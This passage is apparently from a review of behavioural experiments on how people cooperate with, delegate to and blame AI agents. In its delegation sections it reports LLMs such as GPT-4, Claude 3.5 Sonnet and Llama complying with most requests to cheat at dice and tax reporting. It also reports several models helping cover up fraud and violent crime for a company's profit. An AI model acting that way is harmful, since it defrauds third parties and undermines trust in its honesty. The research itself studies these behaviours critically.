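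Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice because a person could have pursued her own interests instead, whereas a machine just does what its designers built or trained it to do. If so, people refuse to repay the machine because they don't think it made a real choice. Strasser and Wilby similarly claimed that machines can't reconsider their goals. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people think an AI agent loses nothing when they take its points.

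A follow-up of four experiments counts somewhat against the simpler thought. The researchers told half the participants that the AI agent earned money for an institution it represented, and these participants still exploited it in the trust game. But taking $1.40 from an institution may not trouble people much more than taking it from a machine, and Karpus and colleagues accept that an institution differs from a particular person who loses out.

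Upadhyaya and Galizzi (2023), in *In bot we trust?*, repeated the trust game with 539 people, all in the role of the second player. Of these, 58% repaid their partner's trust when the partner was human, and 42% did when it was a bot. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of honesty and humility were about 11.5 percentage points more likely to repay. But the gap between human and bot partners did not depend significantly on any measured personality trait or on whether people viewed AI favourably.

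### The United States and Japan

Nearly all the early experiments took place in Western countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the 2021 experiments. The table gives the percentage who cooperated. For the trust game, it counts only second players.

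| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Karpus and colleagues conclude that exploitation of cooperative machines is absent in Japan, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The ten-point gap in the Japanese trust game wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real gap. If Japan did have a gap of the size they observed across the two games, a study like theirs would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. They have better evidence that the gap in the trust game is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it is uncertain whether the same is true for the prisoner's dilemma.

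After the game, people who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 when the partner was human and 0.7 when it was an AI agent. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI agent and reported about as much guilt after exploiting a human. This might explain why they exploited AI agents less than Americans did, though the study shows only a correlation.

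The Japanese participants' guilt does not show that people in Japan are readier to see machines as responsible. Guilt is about whether we have wronged someone, and a being such as a baby can be wronged without being able to do wrong itself. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel pleasure and pain, which would make robots possible victims rather than culprits. They also suggest that Japanese participants may have worried more about their reputation, or imagined that a human would lose out, although no human received the agent's points and the researchers never suggested that one would.

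### Who gets the machine's money

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) read the instructions for 160 earlier experiments to find out what participants were told about the machine's earnings. In 132 experiments, the instructions didn't mention these earnings. In 14 the machine supposedly earned the money, and in five nobody did. The other nine paid a person, who was the programmer in two experiments and a "token player" with no connection to the machine in seven.

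The researchers then compared all these arrangements in one experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made the decisions being studied. Some played a dictator game, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other has no say. The rest played a game with an earlier move, in which the first player either settles the outcome or lets the second player choose between the same kind of options.

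Suppose your partner moves first and lets you choose between £10 for yourself and £4 for them, or £8 each. Letting you choose was kind if your partner could instead have taken £12 and left you £3, but unkind if they could have given you £12 and kept £3. When the partner was a machine, an algorithm imitated the choices people had made in that role. Each participant made 30 decisions and was paid for one picked at random.

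The table combines the two games. The last column is the weight people put on their partner's earnings, compared with their own, when they were ahead.

| Partner | Generous choices | Weight on partner |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| A machine whose money goes to a token player | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| A machine whose money goes to its programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| A machine that keeps its money | 13.4% | about 0 |
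| A machine whose money goes to nobody | 9.4% | about 0 |
| A machine, with no information about its money | 14.5% | about 0 |

A weight of 0.35 means that someone who is ahead would give up about 53p to make her partner £1 better off. This fell to about 31p when a machine was playing but a human got its money, and to almost nothing when no human got the money. Falling behind bothered people about equally with every type of partner.

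Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people reciprocate with machines when a human benefits but not otherwise, which makes sense because there is then nobody to repay. Earlier studies therefore need careful reading. Upadhyaya and Galizzi, for example, did not tell participants who would get the bot's money, and von Schenk and colleagues found that people who weren't told behaved much as if no human would get it.

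The first part depends on what "reciprocate" means. With a human partner, a kind first move added 0.13 to the weight participants gave the partner's earnings, and an unkind one added 0.10. By the same arithmetic as before, someone who was ahead would give up about 92p to make a kind partner £1 better off, and about 82p for an unkind one. So people hardly distinguished between kindness and unkindness, even in humans. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that participants gave some general weight to their partner's earnings and were unusually forgiving. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about whom people want to have money than about whose intentions they recognise.

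People were about as generous to the token player, who had done nothing, as to the programmer, who had at least some influence on the machine's behaviour. This suggests they were not thanking the person behind the machine for its kindness, since we would then expect them to favour the programmer. They may have credited the machine with good intentions but seen no point in thanking it unless somebody got the money. A simpler explanation is that they were considerate towards a person who would gain or lose by their choice, and the machine's conduct made little difference. Researchers could test these explanations by using dice to choose the first move for a token player. If people were just as generous then, they would not be crediting the machine.

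Participants who played without knowing where the machine's money went seem to have believed what suited them. Afterwards, 41.9% of them said that nobody got it, and 3.8% thought the experimenters kept it. Among 150 people who were shown the same instructions but didn't play, only 18.2% thought nobody got the money, and 21.4% thought the experimenters did. The players had a motive to believe that their selfishness hurt no one. Two different assistants classified the answers, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

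The same temptation exists outside the laboratory, where a person or company nearly always profits from what a machine does. When von Schenk and colleagues asked a chatbot from the company Replika whether to buy its premium version, it encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT answered that such payments don't benefit it personally, but did not mention that its developer, OpenAI, earns money from them. Someone who cheats a company's automated purchasing agent may find it convenient to ignore who loses the money.

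### When ChatGPT moves for a person

In a newer experiment, it was clear that the machine was playing for a person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games in pairs. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one player's moves, but that player still received the money. In some groups chance decided whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the player decided. The partner usually made two decisions in advance, one for a move by the person and one for a move by ChatGPT.

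People treated the other player worse when ChatGPT chose that player's moves. The share who trusted fell from 74% to 62%, and people who had been trusted returned about 8% less. Cooperation fell from 56% to 49% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 76% to 70% in the stag hunt. Average offers in the ultimatum game fell by about 6%. Karpus and colleagues found a much larger difference between how often Americans repaid a human and how often they repaid an AI agent. The games and participants were different, but we would expect this contrast if people are more considerate when a human will get the money.

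The remaining difference needs another explanation, because the same person gained or lost either way. According to Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, participants expected ChatGPT to be selfish, although it mostly made generous choices. The original paper supports the claim about expectations, since participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. This conflicts with the 2021 experiments, in which people expected AI agents to cooperate as much as humans. Karpus and colleagues had described their agent as reasoning like a person, but expectations were no lower in a follow-up without that description. People may have had more definite opinions about ChatGPT than about an unnamed "AI agent".

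Low expectations can explain why people trusted less, but not why they returned less after ChatGPT had already trusted them. Participants' own account helps explain the lower returns: they said they cared less about equality when AI made the other person's decision. Using AI therefore seems to have made participants care less about the person it was deciding for, as it did in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment.

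The ultimatum game is the part of the study closest to Blount's experiment. People demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person, with the average minimum offer they would accept rising from 4.12 to 4.17. If they had seen ChatGPT as a random device, they should have accepted lower offers from it. They might have seen a low offer from ChatGPT as deliberate, or blamed the person who would profit from it. But the difference is only about 1%, and the paper's broader measure of reactions to intentions did not differ significantly between ChatGPT and humans. We can conclude little from this result, except that people seem to be less lenient toward ChatGPT's offers than toward a random device's.

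People apparently didn't hold the choice to use ChatGPT against the other player much. They were no less generous when a player had chosen to hand over the decision than when chance had handed it over. They did treat players somewhat better if they had kept a decision they could have handed over, which may have been a reward for the effort. Even when ChatGPT was adjusted to the player's answers to seven personality questions, partners earned less than they would have with a human making the moves.

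The design may have exaggerated the effect, because people asked to make two decisions side by side, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, may think the decisions ought to differ. The effect disappeared when people made a single decision without knowing which partner they faced. Perhaps the uncertainty led them to give their partner the benefit of the doubt, or perhaps nothing had prompted them to think about the difference between a human and ChatGPT.

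### Machines that people take for humans

In all these experiments, except for the last group in Dvorak and colleagues' study, people knew whether a machine was making the moves. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, half of them with another person and half with a bot. They told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses, and punishes a partner who keeps defecting.

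People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. Human pairs cooperated less as the game went on, while the bots kept their partners' cooperation steady. But people who thought they were playing with a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, which was enough to cancel the bots' advantage. This gap was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far.

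This behaviour was costly, since players who cooperated more tended to earn more, with bots as well as with humans. The researchers told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but these participants behaved essentially the same as people who hadn't been told.

In a long game, a player may cooperate only because she wants her partner to cooperate next time, so these figures don't measure gratitude alone. People were more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review this and later studies and call people's lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty". They distinguish responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to repay that partner. A player can expect a bot to punish her for defecting without thinking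 that she owes it anything.

The false labels also show why we can't use reciprocity to determine whether a machine has intentions. People who played with a human but thought their partner was a bot cooperated less, even though that partner really had intentions. People who played with the bot, S++, but thought it was human cooperated more, even though the label couldn't have given S++ any intentions it otherwise lacked. In both cases, cooperation depended on what people believed about their partner.

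Americans' readiness to exploit AI agents doesn't show that the agents lack intentions, because people can be wrong about who has a mind. A game with dice can show how people react to an unintended result because we already know that dice have no intentions. We don't know that about AI agents, so people's reactions to them can't settle whether they have intentions.

These results give designers a reason to let machines pass as human. In Dvorak and colleagues' single-round games, people who weren't sure whether they were dealing with a human or a machine didn't treat other humans worse, though Karpus and colleagues had worried in 2021 that they might. But Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues doubt that better cooperation would automatically justify the deception, and they note that a machine can't get someone's permission to pass as human without revealing that it's a machine. They think people would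 have to agree on a general policy in advance.

### Descriptions of a machine's mind

If cooperation depends on what people believe about a machine, it matters how easily those beliefs change. Psychologists distinguish between seeing something as having agency, meaning it can plan and control itself, and seeing it as having experience, meaning it can feel. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) suspected that these perceptions lead to different kinds of behaviour.

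Researchers first had 730 people play a dictator game and a trust game with robots shown in pictures, some more human-looking than others. People gave more in the dictator game to robots that seemed more able to feel, and sent more in the trust game to robots that seemed more able to plan. Since the pictures might also have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness, the researchers then described robots in words to 150 new participants, saying that a robot could or couldn't feel pain, and that it could or couldn't plan its actions and control itself. The first description affected gifts and the second affected trust, as the researchers had predicted.

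Of the two, agency seems closer to what responsibility requires. But sending money to a robot that can plan may only mean that you expect it to return some, much as you would put more money into a machine that looked well made. For nearly all the pictures, people on average sent more than half their money, more than people usually send to humans. Oudah and colleagues connect this with betrayal aversion, the reluctance to risk being let down by another person, beyond the reluctance to lose money. If that is right, people trust the robot partly because they *don't* think it can betray them, and sending more would be a sign of what Baier called reliance.

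Emotional displays can also affect cooperation. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people cooperated with agents that displayed emotions such as joy and sadness about as much as with humans. Yasseri and colleagues mention other influences, including an AI system's assigned gender and how warm and competent it seems. A designer can easily add a sad face to an agent without changing how it makes decisions, so any resulting increase in cooperation is not evidence that the agent is sorry.

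### Norms in mixed groups

People's treatment of machines may also depend on what they think others approve of. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, ran five studies with 7,917 people in a simple artificial society. Some members could help others, some could punish, and some decided whom to trust. People treated machines differently from humans in these roles. How much trust members gained by following a norm depended on whether people thought it was generally agreed on. In a later study that Yasseri and colleagues cite, rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners people assumed were machines.

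Followers of Strawson might find this encouraging. If most people came to agree that we should repay a machine's help, our practice of holding each other responsible would have changed. At present that practice is hardly settled. If we treated people's current responses as settling the matter, we might have to say that an AI agent deserves more credit in Tokyo than in New York, or that it becomes more trustworthy when someone adds a sentence to its description. People could also agree to repay machines only because doing so keeps a useful system going, just as drivers let buses pull out without having to feel grateful to them.

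## Experiments on delegating decisions to machines

Omar told his agent only to keep the kitchen stocked as cheaply as possible. He might have kept the agreement with Ruth if he had needed to phone her to cancel it. Ruth might be angrier with a man who phoned her than with one whose software sent a message. Researchers have tested whether people behave worse when they act through a machine, and whether others then treat them more leniently, usually in experiments with small sums of money.

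People often pass up profitable lies because they would be uncomfortable seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. They can reduce this discomfort by keeping plausible deniability, which means acting so that they can still claim, perhaps even to themselves, that they never asked for anything wrong.

### Cheating at dice

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported the number after each roll, and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

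In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left this to a simple program. Some gave the program explicit rules for what to report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, which were accurate, sometimes too high, or always six. A last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

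| Who or what made the reports | What cheating required | Stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entering a false number | about 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | Writing a false number into a rule | about 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Choosing inflated examples | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | Turning the dial away from accuracy | about 15% |

In a second study, 205 people again had to report the rolls themselves, while another 596 could choose whether to delegate to one of the programs. About half of these delegated, whichever method they had, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first study. Dishonest people may be keener to delegate, but that can't explain the first study's results, because it assigned people to the methods at random.

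The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch off "maximize accuracy" as cheating, and a person might do that without thinking of it as a lie. But between a third and a half of the cheaters in this group turned the dial all the way to profit, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

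Deniability explains most of the pattern. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say that a one should become a six, but she still has a good idea of what will happen. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were right. A participant who chose the examples full of sixes therefore had roughly the knowledge and control that blame requires, and she seems as much to blame as someone who typed in the sixes.

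Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. Deniability can't explain the drop, because "if the die shows 1, report 6" is a blatant lie. Perhaps it is easier to write one dishonest rule in advance than to misreport each roll after seeing it. Or people may feel less responsible for reports that a machine makes for them. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking some participants to write rules that they must then follow themselves.

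Outside the laboratory, people often give machines goals and leave the details open, as Omar did. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that were told to maximise profit. These urged drivers to move elsewhere so that an artificial shortage would push up fares, though probably nobody had told the algorithms to do that.

### Asking a person and asking a language model

These first studies can't show whether people ask machines for more dishonesty than they ask of each other, because people don't usually instruct each other with dials. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people write instructions in ordinary English, one for a human agent and one for an LLM. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The study found no evidence that people asked the LLM for more cheating than they asked of the human.

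The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The human agents earned up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing could cost them money. Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. But when the principal wanted the maximum, only 42% of humans complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The difference remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for a machine and GPT-4 those written for a person.

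A further study used a tax-reporting task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Someone who had earned a dollar would keep 65 cents by declaring all of it, or the whole dollar by declaring nothing. The 695 principals wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machine agents 82.9%. This difference was statistically significant but small, and independent readers of the instructions didn't notice it. When principals asked agents to declare nothing, 26% of human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied 61% of the time.

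A dishonest principal who delegates to a human has to find someone willing to cheat on request, and most people in these studies weren't. GPT-4 usually complied, so machines could increase the total amount of cheating even if people became no more inclined to ask for it.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the machines from cheating. They gave 55 requests for maximum cheating at dice to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Llama complied with 79% of them and the others with 98%. The researchers then added one of three messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, the second was a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was a flat ban on misreporting. They put the message either in the system prompt, where a deployer writes standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

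GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received and wherever the message was placed. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, placing either of the two reminders at the end of the user's message also led to mostly honest reports, except with Llama.

This is not very reassuring, because a user who wants to cheat won't add a ban to her own request. The deployer would have to add it automatically and anticipate each kind of cheating.

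The results also bear on whether these models respond to moral reasons, which Fischer and Ravizza require of a responsible agent. In the dice game, three of the four models responded much better to an order than to a reminder that what they were doing was dishonest. An employee who behaved this way would seem obedient rather than honest. But the dishonesty cost the experimenters only a few cents, so the moral reason against it was weak, and a model that ignores it may still respond to a stronger one.

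### Newer models

These tests used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and even Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, so the compliance rates may be quite wrong for current models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes tests of 16 LLMs, some of them newer, on a much more serious task. The experimenters instructed the models to protect a company's profits and tested whether they would help cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT 5.2 resisted.

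Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also complied with 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. A model can apparently resist covering up a violent crime and still report false sixes for a few cents, so we can't assume that newer models would refuse the dice requests just because they refuse worse ones. Newer models also aren't always better at refusing to take part in serious crimes. In preliminary tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stated that it was covering up fraud and violence for profit.

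### Leniency when a machine fails

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) studied what happens to people after they delegate. At a German university, 149 participants each tried to solve ten logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For 76 of them the agent was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that made errors as often as the people in the room. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and if it was right, a third person received extra money. The participant who decided gained nothing directly from a right answer.

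The third person could then raise or lower that participant's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. She chose an amount for each possible case before learning which had occurred. The table gives the average change in units.

| Available agent and outcome | Participant used her own answers | Participant delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Human, success | +20.28 | +20.94 |
| Machine, success | +23.78 | +27.00 |
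| Human, failure | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Machine, failure | +8.53 | +12.96 |

When a machine failed, the person who had delegated to it did 4.43 units (44 cents) better than if she had failed by herself, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a human who failed gained her only 0.97 units, which may well be due to chance. After a success, delegating made no significant difference, whether to a machine or a human. Feier and colleagues conclude that it is easier to avoid punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person.

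The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On average, people rewarded even failure, so the delegators got larger rewards rather than milder punishments. The significant result also compares delegating to a machine with doing the work oneself, whereas the conclusion compares delegating to a machine with delegating to a human. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a gap as large as that between 4.43 and 0.97 would appear about one time in five even if the kind of agent made no difference. People who delegated to a machine also did 3.22 units better after a success. That could be chance too, but perhaps participants approved of using the algorithm regardless of the outcome.

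It isn't clear that these delegators had done anything wrong, either. The algorithm did as well as the average participant, and people who delegated tended to think they had done badly on the puzzles. The third person was mostly reacting to bad luck. People were, if anything, slightly kinder when the machine failed, whereas Danaher's retribution gap would lead us to expect them to look for somebody else to punish.

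The participants didn't seem to be hiding behind the machine on purpose. The share who delegated to it, 56%, was not significantly higher than the 46% who delegated to a human. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, more than half the time people let ChatGPT decide whether to trust their partner. They may have wanted to avoid blame for a selfish choice, but delegating also saved them the trouble of writing a justification.

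An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, described by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, suggests the opposite. People could delegate a decision in a trust game either to a human or to an algorithm that copied human play, and nearly three quarters chose the human. Impartial observers also gave larger rewards to those who had chosen the human, whether or not the decision turned out well.

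Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, likewise found less tolerance for people who use machines. They asked 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States how socially appropriate various ways of dividing money were, and paid a bonus to those who gave the most common answer. Participants rated the same division as less appropriate when an LLM made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it. They also thought it more appropriate to reject an LLM's offer in the ultimatum game, where the person the LLM acts for loses her share if the offer is rejected.

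These results may differ from those of Feier and colleagues because of who profits. Their algorithm got a puzzle wrong, and its user gained nothing from the mistake. When an LLM divides money between its user and a stranger, a low offer makes the user look greedy. People may forgive a user whose machine makes a mistake that doesn't benefit her, but not one whose machine gives her too much. If so, Ruth would have little reason to be lenient with Omar, who saved $320 because his agent cancelled.

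Advice from a machine gives people a weak excuse for selfishness, but apparently no better an excuse than advice from a human. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. Then 633 evaluators could spend their own points to punish the choosers, who lost three points for each point spent.

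Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had chosen selfishly without advice. They spent 4.33 points if an AI had recommended the selfish choice and 4.35 if a human had. The reduction was worth about 13p. Evaluators considered the person who chose more responsible when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human, but they didn't punish that person more. Judgments of responsibility may therefore not predict whom people will punish.

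### Sharing a decision with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel asked people about their own sense of responsibility. In their experiment with 399 participants, two deciders could each choose a selfish or a fair option. If both chose the selfish one, they got €12 each and a third person got €2. Otherwise all three got €10. In some groups a computer made the second decider's choice, but a person still received that decider's money. The computer chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier groups, and participants knew this. Other participants decided alone.

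Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible, and guiltier about a selfish outcome, if they shared the decision with a computer rather than another person, because a computer can't really take a share of the blame. They found no such effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt about 2 points less responsible for the outcome with a computer than with a human, and their guilt differed by about 1 point. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

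People who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible for the outcome than people who shared the decision with a human. Sharing it with a computer appears to have reduced felt responsibility by about as much, even though the computer only copied how often other people had been selfish. Guilt did not vary significantly between any of the groups.

Kirchkamp and Strobel found one clear difference between computers and humans. People felt about 19 points more responsible for the other decider's earnings when a computer made that person's choice. This makes sense, because the other decider could no longer look after her own interests.

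Kirchkamp and Strobel also used an unusually simple machine. They call the difference between their human and computer conditions very small, and they deliberately left out the unpredictability of more complex systems. Their participants also had little room for deniability, since each had to pick the selfish option or the fair one and couldn't set a dial to "profit" and leave the rest to the computer. The study therefore doesn't conflict with the dice experiments, in which people were least honest when they could give the least explicit instructions.

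### When delegation helps a group

Acting through a machine can also make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each of them 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose it. A player's fair share was 2 units per round, and if everyone gave that, the fund reached 120 and each player kept 20.

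When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person picked one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when people set up a program themselves, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, the improvement could be due to chance. But people also chose generous programs more often, and completely selfish ones less often, than a model based on earlier human play had predicted.

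The researchers suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices. A player who has delegated her decisions can't stop contributing partway through the game because she is afraid or angry with someone. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* reports a later experiment in which people who delegated were also more likely to contribute, and raised their contributions after their group had failed. Imprecision still kept the groups from succeeding efficiently.

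The benefit of delegating to a machine may come from planning ahead rather than from the machine itself. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work by Celso de Melo, who found that people were fairer when they acted through programs than when they dealt with each other directly. But people were just as fair without a program when they had to state in advance what they would do in every situation.

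Writing rules for the dice program also meant planning ahead, yet it made people less honest. The incentives were quite different, though. Cheating at dice always earned the player money, and only the experimenter lost. In the group game, a player who planned to give nothing risked losing her own money along with everyone else's, so even a fairly selfish person had reason to plan to cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, similarly reports that delegation has made people fairer in some experiments and more selfish or dishonest in others. Delegation seems to help when a person's considered plan is better than what she would do on impulse, and to do harm when she is looking for a way to profit without admitting it.

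In another version, three people played alongside three programs. Five of these groups failed, and 12 of the 15 people in them believed that the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed very slightly more. The players may have found it convenient to blame the programs for the failure.

### Where the moral cost goes

People delegated decisions to other people to avoid blame long before they could delegate to machines. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could appoint someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever gave away the least. In another, people who could punish an unfair division often punished the delegate, and delegates then tended to choose fairer divisions.

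A human delegate who is asked to cheat takes on some of the moral burden. She may feel guilty or lose money, and she may refuse, as most of the human agents in Köbis and colleagues' experiments did when principals asked them to cheat as much as possible. GPT-4 had no pay to lose in those experiments, and nothing in them suggests that it felt bad about cheating. The principals who set the dial to profit apparently found it easier to cheat than they would have on their own, but the program they used was a few lines of arithmetic that could not have felt the discomfort they avoided. When someone delegates a lie to a machine like this, some of the moral burden disappears instead of passing to the machine.

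Her moral responsibility doesn't disappear with it, because she still knows roughly what the machine will do and could have set the dial to accuracy. These participants had enough knowledge and control that their case isn't one of Matthias's responsibility gaps. They may only have felt that they had done less. Omar's case is harder, because he may honestly not have imagined that his agent would break a promise. But the experiments give us reason to doubt people who say they only set a goal, since people who know what will follow can say the same.

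Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and that people always have the option of doing a task themselves. About 74% of the participants in their dice and tax studies with LLMs said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future. A designer could also make the dial display its effect, such as "your rolls add up to 35, and the program will report 60". A participant could still turn the dial toward profit, but she would see that the report would be false.

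## Studies of whom people blame and credit

Psychologists have run many studies in which people read a story like the one about Ruth's strawberries and divide the responsibility for the loss among parties such as Omar, his agent and the company that runs the agent. Participants often give the machine a share of the blame, but the size of that share depends heavily on how the researchers describe the machine and who else appears in the story.

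### Seeing a mind in the machine

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI system more if they think it has a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, including one in which an AI system put high-status people first in line for Covid vaccines. They rated the system's ability to do things like plan and feel emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. Then they divided responsibility among the system, its programmer, the company and the government.

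On average, the AI system got 7.8%, the programmer 40.5%, the company 34.8% and the government 16.9%. For each extra point of mind people perceived in the AI system, they gave it about 3.8 percentage points more and the company about 3 less. On Cohen's f², a standard measure of effect size, the first effect was 0.12, a little below the conventional "medium" of 0.15, and the second was small, at 0.04. These are correlations, so blaming a system may also lead people to think that it meant to do harm.

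Joo therefore ran an experiment with 163 people. Some read about a nameless AI system, and others about one with a personality, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and Star Wars and has a dog. All of them rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. The personality raised the AI system's fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03, a small effect (f² of 0.03). The company's rating also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, though that increase could be due to chance.

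In the last study, 101 people read about an AI system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and again divided 100% of the responsibility. They gave the system 5.8% when it was described without a personality, and 10.2% when it was described as Tony, who played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". The company's share was 29.5% without the personality and 23.2% with it. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation. But Joo used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction, and neither difference would have been significant on the usual two-sided test.

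There is fair evidence that people blame an AI system somewhat more when it seems to have a mind, but only weak evidence that this reduces blame on the company. The company got less blame only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so that more blame for the system meant less for someone else. Joo also advises caution about this result.

The descriptions are also a problem. Readers who accept that Tony makes intentional decisions have already accepted much of what philosophers dispute, so it isn't surprising that they blame him more. Tay's description doesn't mention intentions, but it says that Tay, a vaccine program, owns a dog, so it's hard to know how people understood it.

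Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. They found at most a weak link between how much people blamed the AI system and how much of a mind they thought AI had. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with AI's perceived ability to plan and 0.11 with its perceived ability to feel, and neither differed significantly from zero. However, Nguyen and colleagues asked about the minds of the AI systems that people used in daily life, whereas Joo asked about the mind of the system in the story. Someone may think that her own chatbot has no mind but accept that a fictional system has one.

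### Failing with a partner

Readers of stories usually know who did what, but when a joint task fails, people may have to guess. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people in Japan play ten rounds of a game with each of three partners: a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each round, both players chose whether to take more or give way. If only one took more, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both took more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything.

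To make sure people would be disappointed, the researchers falsely told them that earlier players had averaged 500 yen, and had every partner choose in a random order. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they and their partner had each caused the poor result and how responsible each was for it. Responsibility ratings averaged 3.4 for the human partner, 3.0 for the robot and 3.1 for the computer, differences that could easily be due to chance. People gave themselves about 4, whichever partner they had.

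Kawai and colleagues then compared these ratings with how people saw their partner's mind. Participants whose opinion of the woman's ability to plan fell during the game tended to see her as more of a cause, and so as more responsible. People who thought the robot was good at planning saw it as less of a cause, while people who thought it could feel held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared consistently for the computer.

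The contrast between the robot and the computer is doubtful. The correlation between perceived feeling and responsibility was 0.34 for the robot and 0.28 for the computer. Only the first was statistically significant, but with 48 people, such a small gap is almost no evidence of a real difference.

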